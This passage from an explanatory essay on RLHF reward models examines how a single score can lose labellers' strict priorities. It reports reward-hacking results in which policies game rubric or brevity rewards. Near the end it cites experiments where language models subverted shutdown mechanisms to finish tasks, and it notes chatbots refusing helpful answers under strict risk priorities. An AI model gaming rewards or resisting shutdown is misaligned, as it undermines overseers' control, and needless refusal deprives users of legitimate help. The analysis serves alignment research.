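This is an additive utility with features in place of lives and money. Developers put these scores into the Bradley–Terry model and adjust the weights, and usually the language model as well, to reduce the average of

$$-\ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-[r(x,y^+)-r(x,y^-)]}},$$

where $y^+$ is the response the labeller chose and $y^-$ is the other one. A pair adds 0.13 to this loss if the chosen response leads by 2 points, and 2.13 if it trails by 2. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the procedure as logistic regression on reward differences. Only differences matter, so adding 100 points to every response to the same prompt would change nothing.

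The chatbot, which researchers call the policy, then writes new responses, and the reward model scores them in place of the labellers. Reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

Because the score is a single number, it implies an exchange rate between any two properties that affect it. If $a$ and $b$ are properties that vary continuously, the amount of $b$ that makes up for losing a little $a$ is

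$$\frac{\partial r/\partial a}{\partial r/\partial b}$$

per unit of $a$. This ratio is constant in a weighted sum, but in a neural network it can differ from one response to the next. A network could even learn a score like $L + M/(1+M)$ from the road example, where lives and money have an exchange rate at every point but no sum of money makes up for a whole life.

### A violation worth 11 points

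Suppose labellers give strict priority to avoiding privacy violations. If one response reveals someone's private information and the other doesn't, they choose the one that doesn't. Otherwise they choose the more helpful one. In the training data, helpfulness takes whole-number values from 0 to 10.

This is the official's rule with the variables renamed, so the maximum-margin weights are again 11 and 1. A response gets 11 points for avoiding a violation and 1 for each point of helpfulness.

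| Response | Helpfulness | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 10 | 21 |
| Clean | 0 | 11 |
| Violating | 10 | 10 |
| Violating | 30 | 30 |

In the training range, the least helpful clean response scores 11 and the most helpful violating response scores 10. The model therefore ranks every pair in that range as the labellers do, including any pairs the developer holds out. But a violating response with helpfulness 30 scores 9 points higher than the best clean response in that range. The model predicts with 99.99% confidence that a labeller would prefer the violating response, although every labeller would reject it.

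A response might reach 30 by fully solving a problem that the earlier responses barely touched. It might also reach the same 30 without being more useful, by containing far more of whatever usually accompanied helpfulness in the training data, such as detail or length.

### The final layer and the rest of the network

If the developer freezes the language model and trains only the final layer, the results for weighted sums apply exactly, with features in place of attributes. For example, if the data are separated, gradient descent again approaches the maximum-margin direction. The data are easy to separate because a final layer with 4,096 weights can reproduce almost any 4,000 comparisons.

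However, these results concern the network's features, which need not match anything the labellers think about. The network may spread "avoids a violation" over hundreds of features, and some features may rise quickly with helpfulness and then level off. The exchange rate between privacy and helpfulness can therefore vary even when the exchange rate between features is constant.

Dong, Yu and Poupart (2026) also point out, in *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning*, that a reward model must give the same score to two responses with the same features. However, they prove that richer features can expose more of the cycles that arise from pooling people with different priorities.

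When the developer trains the whole network, the features change along with the weights, so the simple formula for the exchange rate no longer applies. A network could fit the privacy data with the weighted sum or with a bounded curve under which helpfulness never outweighs a violation. Both reproduce all the labellers' choices. The network's structure and the training procedure determine which, if either, the model follows above helpfulness 10.

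### How networks continue beyond their data

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *How Neural Networks Extrapolate*, studied networks built from ReLU units, which pass on positive inputs unchanged and turn negative ones into zero. They proved that when an extremely wide two-layer network of this kind is trained with squared error, its output approaches a linear function along any straight line away from the origin. In their experiments, the predictions of networks of various depths and widths became almost linear soon outside the range of the training data, where a straight line explained more than 99% of their variation.

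In the privacy example, labellers prefer a clean response with helpfulness 10 to one with 9, so the score from a network that fits their choices must still be rising with helpfulness at the edge of the data. If the score continues in a straight line from there, a sufficiently helpful violating response will score higher than any given clean one.

This would happen even if the network had learned the bounded curve exactly within the training range. Suppose its score is 1 for avoiding a violation plus $h/(1+h)$ for helpfulness $h$. The score rises by 1/110 between helpfulness 9 and 10. If it keeps rising at that rate beyond 10, a violating response ties with a clean one of helpfulness 0 when its own helpfulness reaches 20, and with a clean one of helpfulness 10 when it reaches 120. Under the weights of 11 and 1, these ties come at 11 and 21. The curve delays the ties, but they still occur because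 the score continues in a straight line instead of following $h/(1+h)$, which stays below 1.

Xu and colleagues also proved that these networks can learn a linear rule everywhere if the training data cover all directions. That helps a developer whose labellers choose by a weighted sum, but not one whose labellers choose by strict priority.

Many language models use smoother units such as GELU, which the theorem does not cover. In *Exactness at Inference*, Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026) measured a network of GELU units and found that its predictions diverged from the target on both sides, even though a single GELU unit levels off on one side.

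Layer normalization, which rescales the values inside a network to a standard size, has a larger effect. Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne (2025) proved in *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* that a single such layer keeps an infinitely wide network's expected output bounded, however far the input is from the training data. In tests, small networks without the layer continued the trend at the edge of the data, while those with it soon levelled off. Language models contain many normalization layers, so we should not assume that a large reward model's score rises in a straight line forever.

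Both theorems also concern squared error, not the Bradley–Terry loss, and inputs that are lists of numbers. A reward model's input is text, and a response can be far more helpful than any in the training data while using only ordinary words. The theory therefore gives a reason to expect a crossing point in some networks, but we cannot use it to locate one in a particular reward model.

### Labellers who do not fit the assumed model

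Labellers may follow neither a strict priority nor a weighted sum. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should receive a donated kidney. The participants compared pairs of hypothetical patients and explained their reasoning.

Ten of the 20 participants used thresholds or other non-linear versions of a patient's attributes. Someone might count a patient's age only above 60. Some participants narrowed down the attributes before deciding, which resembles a priority rule. Some gave patients points for favourable attributes, which resembles tallying. Four changed their opinions during the interview, and six expressed uncertainty about their judgments.

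The thresholds fit the earlier finding that quadratic utilities predicted most people's kidney choices better than linear ones. A neural network can learn a threshold from enough examples, so thresholds are mostly a problem for simple linear models. Changes of opinion are harder because they leave no fixed ranking for any model to learn. Twenty interviews can show that such rules exist but not how common they are, and people may not judge chatbot responses the way they judge patients.

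*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how much harm a slightly wrong model of the human does when a system infers rewards from watching a person act. The data are demonstrations instead of comparisons, but the estimation is similar. The learner assumes that people are more likely to take better actions and looks for the reward that makes the observed actions most likely.

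Hong and colleagues first show that a small error in the assumed model of the human can cause a large error in the inferred reward. For any assumed model, any record of actions from a continuous range, and any tolerance, however small, some possible human stays within that tolerance of the model and would most likely have produced the recorded actions. Yet the squared error in the parameters of the reward inferred for that person is more than half its largest possible value. Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the proof constructs a person whose behaviour departs from the model at exactly the recorded actions.

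Their second result limits the damage under an extra assumption. Suppose the logarithm of each action's probability curves downward, as a function of the reward's parameters $\theta$, at a rate of at least $c$. Then

$$\text{expected squared error in } \theta \le \frac{2}{c} \times \text{average KL divergence},$$

where the KL divergence measures how far the true human's choice probabilities are from the assumed ones, and is zero if they match. In tests on simple grid worlds and the video game *Lunar Lander*, with simulated biases and with real human demonstrations, small errors in the human model did not cause large errors in the reward.

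This reassurance does not extend to the privacy example. Hong and colleagues assume that a single reward fits the data best and set aside the case where several fit equally well. In the privacy example, any weight above 10 for avoiding a violation, relative to 1 for a point of helpfulness, fits the labellers' choices. The curvature in a logit also depends on $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the predicted probability of a choice. As the predictions approach certainty, the curvature approaches zero and the limit on the error grows without bound.

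Even a nearly accurate learned reward does not guarantee good results. Hong and colleagues note that some environments amplify small differences between the learned and true rewards, so we cannot bound how badly a system will perform without knowing the environment.

### Why optimization finds the untested trade-offs

An ordinary accuracy test counts each kind of pair as often as it occurs. Optimization looks for the highest scores, however rare they are.

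Suppose that before any training against the reward model, 999 in 1,000 of the chatbot's responses are clean, with helpfulness between 0 and 10, and the other is a violating response with helpfulness 30. If we draw two responses at random, weights of 11 and 1 rank the pair differently from the labellers only when one response is violating and the other is clean. This happens in 0.2% of pairs, so test accuracy would be 99.8%.

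Suppose the developer has the chatbot write $n$ responses and keeps the one with the highest score. The violating response scores 30 and no clean response can score more than 21, so the developer keeps the violating response whenever it is among the $n$.

| Responses to choose from | Chance that the selected response is a violation |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% |
| 10 | 1% |
| 100 | 9.5% |
| 1,000 | 63% |
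| 10,000 | 99.995% |

The reward model and its accuracy are the same in every row. Reinforcement learning can shift outputs toward the high-scoring response more than this kind of selection can, because each round of training makes that response more common in the next.

Accuracy is therefore a poor guide to how much harm a reward model's errors will do. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) shows that the harm depends on the policy being trained. Ranking a bad response too high may do no harm if its score is still below the policy's current average, or if the policy hardly ever writes it. The paper proposes an accuracy measure that ignores the first kind of error. The privacy model scores the violating response above every clean one, so its error is not of that kind and is harmless only as long as the policy almost never produces such a response.

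A more capable policy may find these responses sooner. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) reports training policies of four sizes against an AI judge that reasons before it scores. The largest, an 8-billion-parameter policy, reached the highest quality by a separate measure, but its quality began to decline after about 130 steps. The 4-billion-parameter policy peaked at around step 320, and the two smallest peaked near the end of the recorded training. The paper suggests that larger policies may exploit a judge's weaknesses earlier, but says the results do not identify the cause.

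### What experiments with rewards have found

No published experiment appears to have trained a large reward model on strict-priority choices and then tested it on larger trade-offs than those in its training data. Duan and colleagues name wrong extrapolation beyond the training data as a primary source of reward hacking, in which a policy earns high scores for behaviour people do not want. They attribute it to noisy or conflicting labels and to superficial cues such as length, and do not examine strict priorities.

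The nearest direct evidence comes from *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, in which Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) trained 54 reward models based on two families of small language models, GPT-2 and SmolLM2. They trained some on comparisons about helpfulness, some on harmlessness, and some on both.

Models trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness ("mixed models") often did worse than the specialized ones. Tanwar and Atanasova found that, of the test items at least one of the two specialized models had judged correctly, the mixed model also got an average of 57% right on helpfulness tasks and 62% on harmlessness tasks. In one test with deliberately misleading responses, the harmlessness models averaged 65% accuracy, the helpfulness models 23% and the mixed models 22%. Even when a mixed model ranked a pair correctly, its scores tended to be closer to zero.

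A single score can thus lose some of what people expressed about each goal. But these models are tiny by current standards. The tests also did not vary how much helpfulness was at stake, so they do not show whether a larger gain would have outweighed a harm that the models otherwise ranked correctly.

Experiments with larger systems have tested the effect of optimizing a weighted sum, though designers chose the weights. In rubric-based training, an AI judge checks a response against a list of criteria and adds up the points. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) applies this to medical advice with a 4-billion-parameter policy. Training raised the policy's score from 26.6 to 32.1 on the kind of criteria it rewarded, but the score fell from 54.1 to 26.0 on separate criteria that physicians had written to check whether the answer got the main decision right. An AI judge assigned both sets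 of scores.

One trained policy answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for that case. One criterion was that the answer must not bury the referral to a doctor in a long text.

The researchers could see the problem in the reward before training. They edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Mentioning one more relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9, about as much as rewording alone changed it. A policy could therefore gain more than 6 points by dropping the most important advice and mentioning an extra item.

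Shortening the answers or changing the weights barely helped. Grouping the same criteria and requiring every criterion in a group to hold recovered about a third of the loss, which suggests that adding up the points was part of the cause. The equivalent score for writing tasks rose by 16 points, so the effect was not universal.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that 90.2% of the weight in the rubrics it examines rewards an answer for containing something. Listing all the ways an answer can mislead is much harder, so a policy can usually gain more by adding material than it loses if some of that material is misleading.

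*Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) reports a similar failure in a policy trained with one reward for correctness and another for brevity. With the usual ways of combining the two, the policy learned to give a bare guess. It found a correct answer within four attempts on 14% to 22% of problems, compared with 48% and 63% for two policies of different sizes trained on correctness alone. Reducing the weight on brevity could delay the collapse but did not reliably prevent it.

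In the privacy example, the violating response outscores every clean one. Here, an answer that was both correct and brief would have earned the highest possible reward, but brevity was much easier for the policy to achieve. A policy can therefore fail to produce the best response even when the developers' weights rank it first.

The damage can also start after real improvement. In a medical experiment from *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy's score on a separate benchmark rose to 31.2% by about step 240 and then fell, while its score on the training rubric kept rising to 72%, so a developer who watched only the training score would have missed the decline.

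### Keeping the policy close to its starting point

Developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from the starting model, so that the policy keeps producing the kinds of response on which they trained the reward model. The usual objective is

$$\text{average score} - \beta \times \text{KL divergence from the starting policy},$$

where $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy under this objective multiplies each response's original probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and rescales the results to add up to 1.

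Suppose the starting policy writes a clean response with helpfulness 10 in 999 of 1,000 cases and a violating response in the other. The table shows how often the best policy would violate under different penalties. The last column gives the factor by which one extra point of helpfulness multiplies a response's odds.

| Strength of penalty $\beta$ | Violations if the violating response has helpfulness 30 | Violations if it has helpfulness 100 | Effect of one point of helpfulness on the odds |
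|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 89% | Nearly 100% | × 2.72 |
| 2 | 8.3% | Nearly 100% | × 1.65 |
| 5 | 0.6% | 99.99% | × 1.22 |
| 10 | 0.25% | 73% | × 1.11 |
| 20 | 0.16% | 4.9% | × 1.05 |

A penalty of 5 works well against a violating response with helpfulness 30 but fails almost completely against one with helpfulness 100. A penalty of 20 works against both, but it leaves the policy little incentive to become more helpful.

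Other work describes the same trade-off. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that the penalty keeps the reward accurate by keeping the policy near its starting point, which also limits how much the policy can learn. In the medical experiments of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a penalty strong enough to restore the physicians' score left the policy close to the untrained model on both scores. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) adds that the penalty limits the damage from a faulty reward but does not repair the reward.

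Whether a modest penalty is enough depends partly on how often extreme errors occur. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved that the approach can work well when errors in the reward are light-tailed, meaning that large ones are very rare. If the errors are heavy-tailed, extreme ones are more common, and some policies can earn an arbitrarily high reward while being no more useful than the starting model. The reward models that Kwa and colleagues measured looked light-tailed, but they warn that future sources of reward may not be. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proposes replacing KL divergence with a related measure, Rényi divergence, that limits the influence of extreme scores.

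### Bounded features

Another reply is that real features cannot grow forever. Many language models normalize their features just before the final layer, which limits the overall size of the list $z$. The size of the score can then never exceed the size of the weights times the size of the features:

$$|r| \le \|w\|\,\|z\|.$$

A bound on the score protects the labellers' priority only if it keeps the contribution from helpfulness below the value of avoiding a violation. If helpfulness can contribute up to 40 points, for example, avoiding a violation must be worth more than 40. But helpfulness never exceeded 10 in the training data, so fitting that data required a value no higher than 11.

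Limiting labellers to a scale from 0 to 10 would not help either. The scale limits the ratings they can give, but the reward model scores the text, and the policy can write text unlike anything they rated.

### Training on severe cases

Developers can also add the missing comparisons. Suppose they show labellers a violating response with helpfulness 30 and a clean one with helpfulness 10, and the labellers choose the clean one. The most helpfulness that labellers have given up to avoid a violation is now 20 points, so the maximum-margin weight for avoiding a violation rises from 11 to 21. The clean response then scores 31 and the violating one 30.

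But a clean response with helpfulness 0 now scores only 21 and still loses to the violating one. To fix this too, the developers need labellers to compare those two responses directly, which raises the weight to 31. Adding easier comparisons would not raise it. *From Approximation to Emergence* argues more generally that if every rejected response in the reward data is obviously bad, the model may learn when to refuse but not how to recognize subtle falsehoods.

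In robotics, *Position* (2026) argues that reward models need explicit examples of bad behaviour, because a good reward depends on the contrast between good and bad. The models it examines agreed with human rankings less often on tasks that required finer execution.

Data on severity can improve a reward model's rankings. In *Configurable Reward Model for Balanced Safety Alignment*, Jiang, Khodabande and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model to score responses under a written safety policy. They ordered types of violation by severity, then created pairs of policies in which the stricter one forbade more of these types. Adding these pairs to the training data raised the model's accuracy on new pairs of the same kind from 58% to 76%.

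Jiang and colleagues did not test whether a policy could exploit the resulting score, and they do not claim that the severity results extend to pairs made in other ways. A reward model can also learn that one violation is worse than another without learning how much helpfulness either should outweigh. To learn that, it needs training data with conflict pairs whose responses differ greatly in helpfulness.

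Developers can keep collecting such pairs by asking labellers about the responses the policy has learned to write. Each round moves the crossing point beyond the worst trade-off found so far. If violating responses can have a helpfulness of at most 40, the process can end once labellers have chosen a clean response with helpfulness 0 over a violating one with helpfulness 40. If there is no maximum, the policy can always find a violating response beyond the latest crossing point, and developers have to notice it before they can ask labellers about it.

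## Models and data that preserve a priority

Developers can change the model to score helpfulness and privacy on separate scales, instead of using new comparisons to track the crossing point. Alternatively, they can keep the single score and ask labellers better questions from the start.

### An ordered list of rewards

*Inferring Lexicographically-Ordered Rewards from Preferences* (Hüyük, Zame and van der Schaar, 2022) replaces the single score with several scores in order of priority. Its method, LORI, estimates the scores and their order together from pairwise choices. The priority rules that researchers fitted to shoppers only order a given list of product features, whereas LORI also learns how to combine raw features into criteria.

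For each reward $r_i$ on the list, the chance that option $x$ counts as clearly better than option $y$ is

$$P(x \succ_i y) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\alpha_i[r_i(x)-r_i(y)-\varepsilon_i]}}.$$

The tolerance $\varepsilon_i$ is the lead at which this chance reaches one half, and $\alpha_i$ describes how reliably the person acts on larger leads. Swapping $x$ and $y$ gives the chance that $y$ is clearly better. The remaining probability, $P(x \equiv_i y)$, is the chance that the two options count as equal on this reward, in which case the next reward decides. With two rewards,

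$$P(x \text{ over } y) = P(x \succ_1 y) + P(x \equiv_1 y)\,P(x \succ_2 y).$$

With one reward and no tolerance, this is the ordinary logit.

Suppose the first reward is the number of lives saved and the second is money saved in millions of dollars, each with a tolerance of 0.5 and an $\alpha$ of 20. The model then gives the official at least a 99.99% chance of choosing the scheme that saves one more life, whether the other scheme saves an extra \$10 million or \$40 billion. When both schemes save the same number of lives, it predicts that she will choose the one that saves more money.

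But her record doesn't guarantee that LORI will find this version. If the first reward is 11 points per life plus 1 point per million dollars, the model reproduces her 200 choices just as well and still predicts that she will take the \$40 million. A penalty on squared weights would favour the strict version, because the squares of its weights, 1 and 1, add up to 2, while those of 11 and 1 add up to 122. But the penalty would also favour the strict version for an official who values a life at \$50 million, and the model would then wrongly predict that official's choice between a life and \$100 million.

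Hüyük and colleagues tested LORI on simulated cancer treatment. The simulated experts' first priority was for a patient's average white blood cell count to reach 5, and their second was for the tumour to be as small as possible. After learning from 1,000 comparisons of treatment histories, LORI predicted 92.4% of new comparisons correctly. A single-reward version, T-REX, predicted 89.1%, and a method that inferred a single reward from the treatments themselves predicted 88.1%.

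Hüyük and colleagues then trained treatment policies on the learned rewards. Under the experts' true preferences, LORI's policy was preferable to the simulated clinicians' own treatment 71.5% of the time, compared with 65.7% for T-REX's policy and 75.1% for the best possible one. When the experts' preferences came from a weighted sum, LORI and T-REX predicted them about equally well, at 96.9% and 97.0%.

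The gain in accuracy is modest, and LORI's results varied by about 2.7 points across five runs. Unlike the single rewards, LORI's rewards could also level off at a learned ceiling, which suits a target like a cell count of 5. Some of the advantage may therefore come from the ceiling instead of the priority order.

A second application used real decisions about 3,942 donated livers and 4,070 patients on the American waiting list in 2019. It compared patients' need, based on how soon they would die without a transplant, with the benefit of a transplant, measured in extra days of life. In T-REX's fitted model, a day of need is worth about 1.6 days of benefit, so 104 extra days of life would make up for a 65-day difference in need. In LORI's, need comes first, and Hüyük and colleagues conclude that no benefit can outweigh a difference in need of more than 65 days. They consider this plausible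 because American hospitals receive organ offers according to how sick their patients are.

LORI's first reward still gives benefit a small weight, though, of 0.0001 per day compared with 0.0139 for need. By these rounded weights, about 38 extra years of life would offset a 100-day difference in need. The crossing point is much farther out but still exists. To remove it, an analyst would have to leave benefit out of the first reward.

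LORI also requires the analyst to decide how many rewards to learn. In another simulation, Hüyük and colleagues generated choices from ten ordered rewards and fitted models with one to ten rewards. The error in the predicted probabilities fell sharply with the second and third rewards, then more slowly, and stopped falling after the seventh. A low-priority reward matters only when all the rewards above it tie, so the last three had less effect than the noise in 10,000 comparisons. An analyst can often use a short list, but even if average accuracy is good, the omitted rewards may still matter in the rare cases where they determine the choice.

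### A learned curve for each attribute

*Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment* (Cousins, Keswani and colleagues, 2025) keeps a single score but learns a separate rule for each attribute before adding. The model predicts

$$P(x \text{ over } y) = \sigma\!\left(\sum_i \left[h_i(x_i) - h_i(y_i)\right]\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and each $h_i$ is a learned curve that only rises or only falls. A curve can jump at a threshold, level off or stay flat for an attribute that a person ignores. The curve for one attribute can also depend on the value of another.

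Cousins and colleagues tested the model on choices about which of two patients should receive a kidney. They fitted it separately to each of 15 people in one study, 40 in another, and five simulated people who used thresholds and other simple rules. In each case they trained it on 70% of the choices, used it to predict the rest, and repeated this 20 times.

| Model | Study with 15 people | Study with 40 people | Simulated people |
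|---|---|---|---|
| Logit | 90% | 89% | 85% |
| Additive model with smooth curves | 87% | 84% | 88% |
| Decision tree | 83% | 79% | 82% |
| Neural network | 89% | 86% | 87% |
| Cousins and colleagues' model | 90% | 90% | 89% |

The learned rules predicted real people's choices at most one point more accurately than a logit did. Cousins and colleagues argue that the rules also show how someone decides. In one participant's rules, whether a patient had any dependents mattered much more than how many, and the years of life the patient would gain counted only if the patient had no dependents. A logit fitted to the same choices captured neither pattern, although its accuracy was only two points lower. Cousins and colleagues have not yet tested whether users understand or trust the learned rules.

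If every scheme in the official's record saves between nothing and \$10 million, her choices restrict the model's money curve only within that range. The record fits many continuations beyond it, so the analyst has to choose one, and that choice determines whether the model keeps her priority for lives. If the curve continues upward in a straight line, a large enough saving will outweigh a life. If it stays flat, a life always outweighs money, but the model no longer ranks saving \$40 million above saving \$20 million when lives tie. A curve that keeps rising towards a ceiling would get both right for whole lives.

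Cousins and colleagues derive their model from axioms that include a kind of continuity. For any option and any probability between 0 and 1, there must be another option against which the person would choose the first with exactly that probability. An error-free official violates this axiom because she chooses one scheme over another always, never or, in a complete tie, perhaps half the time. Their general framework also allows a final step that uses only the most important attribute on which the options differ, but the models they tested add up the curves.

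### A limit on harm

Developers can instead learn helpfulness and harm as separate scores and put a limit on harm. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) did this in *Safe RLHF* for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the usual method of training a chatbot with a reward model. Their labellers ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and marked each response as safe or unsafe. They therefore never had to decide how much helpfulness would make up for a harm.

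A reward model learns from the helpfulness rankings. A cost model learns from the harmlessness rankings and safety labels, and gives unsafe responses positive costs and safe ones negative costs. Ideally the policy would earn the highest possible reward $R$ while keeping the cost $C$ of every response at or below zero. Dai and colleagues considered this hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the average cost instead:

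$$\text{maximize average } R \quad \text{so that} \quad \text{average } C \le -d,$$

where a larger $d$ makes the limit stricter.

An average lets good responses make up for bad ones. With $d = 0$, two responses with a cost of −3 would offset one with a cost of 6, so a third of the policy's responses could be harmful.

To enforce the limit, the training procedure maximizes $R - \lambda C$, raising the multiplier $\lambda$ when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy stays below. At any moment the policy is therefore maximizing a weighted sum, but the exchange rate between $R$ and $C$ changes with the policy's behavior.

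As before, in the privacy example, the starting policy writes a clean response with helpfulness 10 in 999 of 1,000 cases and a violating response in the remaining case, and the penalty for moving away from that policy has a strength of 1. Suppose a violation counts as 1, a clean response counts as 0, and the developer allows an average of 0.01.

| Helpfulness of the violating response | Violations with a fixed weight of 11 | Violations with the limit | Multiplier needed |
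|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 89% | 1% | 17.7 |
| 100 | Nearly 100% | 1% | 87.7 |

A fixed weight fails when violating becomes more rewarding, but the multiplier rises to offset the extra reward. The policy still uses its whole allowance of violations, and violates ten times as often as the starting policy. The limit also protects only against harms that the cost model detects, and like a reward model, it can make mistakes on unfamiliar text.

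In Dai and colleagues' experiment, human evaluators judged a 7-billion-parameter chatbot both more helpful and less harmful after three rounds of this training. Li, Ju and Shroff (2026) point out in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual* that the policy and the multiplier can keep oscillating in response to each other, so that the balance is right only on average during training. This is a problem because developers release the final policy, not an average of the earlier ones. Li and colleagues predict the next change in both the policy and the multiplier and correct for it, and they prove that the final policy then ends up near the best one allowed.

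*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints* (2025) notes that the original method gives no probabilistic guarantee of safety and proposes a limit that the policy meets with high confidence. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) trades off reward against cost while the chatbot writes, without changing its weights.

### How a limit differs from a strict priority

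Suppose the road department tells the official to maximize the money saved among schemes that save at least 2 lives. The roundabout saves 3 lives and \$2 million, and the resurfacing saves 2 lives and \$9 million. Both meet the minimum, so she has to approve the resurfacing, although she would approve the roundabout under a strict priority for lives. If the department raises the minimum to 3, she approves the roundabout. If it raises the minimum to 4, neither scheme qualifies and she can't choose between them by this rule, but under a strict priority she would still approve the roundabout.

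A limit therefore works as a strict priority only if the developer sets it at the best achievable level. Skalse, Hammond and colleagues (2022), in *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning*, designed algorithms that find this level during training. One of them improves the policy on both rewards at once, while holding the first within a small tolerance $\tau$ of the level it has reached. It makes slower updates for the second reward so that the first has time to settle.

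Another algorithm by Skalse and colleagues applies the priority to each action. It keeps the actions whose long-run first reward is within $\tau$ of the best, then chooses among them by the second reward. They prove that this leads to a strict priority if $\tau$ is smaller than the smallest gap between any two actions' values. This gap resembles the smallest step that a weighted sum needs, and developers usually cannot know it in advance. With any other tolerance, the total loss on the first reward is at most $\tau/(1-\gamma)$, where $\gamma$ is the factor by which the algorithm discounts each later step. If $\gamma = 0.99$, a tolerance of 0.01 can reduce the total first reward by up to 1 point.

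*Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (2024) reports that methods that learn a value for each action perform very poorly in most cases when they use thresholds. These methods assume that the current situation contains everything relevant to the next action. But if a delivery robot must arrive within an hour, its best speed now depends on how much time it has already used. The paper recommends methods that adjust the policy directly.

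### Asking about larger sums

Returning to the official, suppose the department's new budget allows schemes to differ by up to \$500 million in savings. Her record shows only that she values a life at more than \$10 million. The analyst could give her this pair:

- A new junction saves 3 lives and \$2 million.
- A cheaper design for a tunnel saves 2 lives and \$502 million.

The tunnel saves \$500 million more and one life fewer, so the pair tests an exchange rate of \$500 million per life.

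| Her choice | What the analyst can report | Her predicted choice between one life and \$40 million | Maximum-margin rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | More than \$500 million per life, with no known upper limit | Life | \$501 million |
| Tunnel | Between \$10 million and \$500 million per life, if she adds | Undetermined | \$11 million |

If she chooses the junction, any rate that fits her choice must be above \$500 million, but the analyst still can't tell whether her priority is strict or only steep. The difference no longer matters for the department, because every weighted sum with a rate that high makes the same choice as a strict priority in any pair the budget allows, provided that schemes differ by whole lives.

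If she chooses the tunnel, her priority is not strict, but the fitted rate stays at \$11 million because weights of 11 and 1 already predict that choice. The analyst should therefore report the range instead of the estimate. If the department mainly needs to decide about \$40 million, the analyst should ask about that sum next. Otherwise, to narrow the range quickly, the analyst could ask about \$71 million, which is halfway between \$10 million and \$500 million on a logarithmic scale.

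A single answer might be a mistake. If the official makes the wrong choice 5% of the time, an official who prefers the \$500 million will pick the junction by mistake once in 20 tries, but three times in a row only once in 8,000. Repeating one decisive question a few times takes little work compared with collecting a new record. Even with repetition, people's answers about imaginary sums may differ from what they would do.

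An analyst could also test the same rate by offering a choice between a tenth of an expected life and \$50 million. An additive official would answer both questions the same way. Someone who ignores small differences in lives might choose the junction but take the \$50 million, so asking both questions can reveal a threshold.

Developers can use the same method for a reward model if they can estimate the most helpfulness a policy could gain by committing a violation. Labellers would then need to compare a response that achieves this gain with an unhelpful one that contains no violation. If developers can't produce a response with that much gain, they can still record the largest gain that labellers have turned down and have the system refer any larger trade-off to a person.

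### Priorities that the designer chooses

All these methods try to recover a priority from people's choices, but designers can also write one into an AI system's objective. Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) argue in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* that designers should do this for instructions to shut down. "Non-Archimedean" here means that some values are infinitely larger than others.

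Benavoli and colleagues want a system that shuts down when told to, does not try to prevent or cause its own shutdown, and otherwise does its job well. They cite experiments in which several language models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes subverted a shutdown mechanism to finish a task.

Suppose the value of a task does not depend on whether the system obeys, and the value of obeying does not depend on the task. Benavoli and colleagues show that the utility is a sum of two parts, so a designer can give the system a fixed bonus for obeying. If a task is worth at most 10 points, a bonus of 11 is enough to make the system stop when one task remains. But two remaining tasks can be worth 20 points, in which case the system does better by ignoring the instruction to stop. For $k$ tasks the bonus has to exceed $10k$, so no fixed bonus is enough if $k$ has no limit.

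An infinite bonus for obeying fails too, because every way of obeying then has infinite utility, whether the work is good or bad. Benavoli and colleagues therefore propose a list of two utilities, the first recording only whether the system follows the shutdown instruction and the second how well it does its tasks. Utility from any number of tasks can then add up in the second without affecting the first.

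They advise designers to build in the first utility and learn only the second from people's preferences. For example, if the training data didn't record which instruction the person had given, a model would learn that people like or dislike shutdown depending on whether they chose it more often than not. They leave open how to build such a system in practice.

The earlier score $L + M/(1+M)$ can also meet their requirement if $L$ is replaced by 1 point for obeying and $M$ by $T$, the total value of all completed tasks. But this score doesn't preserve the priority when outcomes are uncertain. Raising $T$ from 1 to 9 adds 0.4 to the utility, so the system would accept up to a 40% risk of disobeying in return. A bonus of 1,000 points for obeying would cut the acceptable risk to 0.04%, but only a strict priority would reduce it to zero.

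### When every action carries a tiny risk

The main difficulty with strict priorities is that they allow no trade-offs, so even a small risk to the top priority can outweigh any benefit to a lower one. Benavoli and colleagues give the example of a robot whose first rule is not to kill. Driving always carries some chance of a fatal accident, so the robot may refuse if someone asks it to take the car and fetch a coffee.

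The same thing would happen to a chatbot that gave strict priority to minimizing the chance of a privacy violation. Suppose a full answer carries a risk of 1 in a million and a one-line refusal carries a risk of 1 in 10 million. The chatbot would always refuse, however helpful the answer. Two useful answers would almost never have exactly the same risk, so helpfulness would rarely break a tie.

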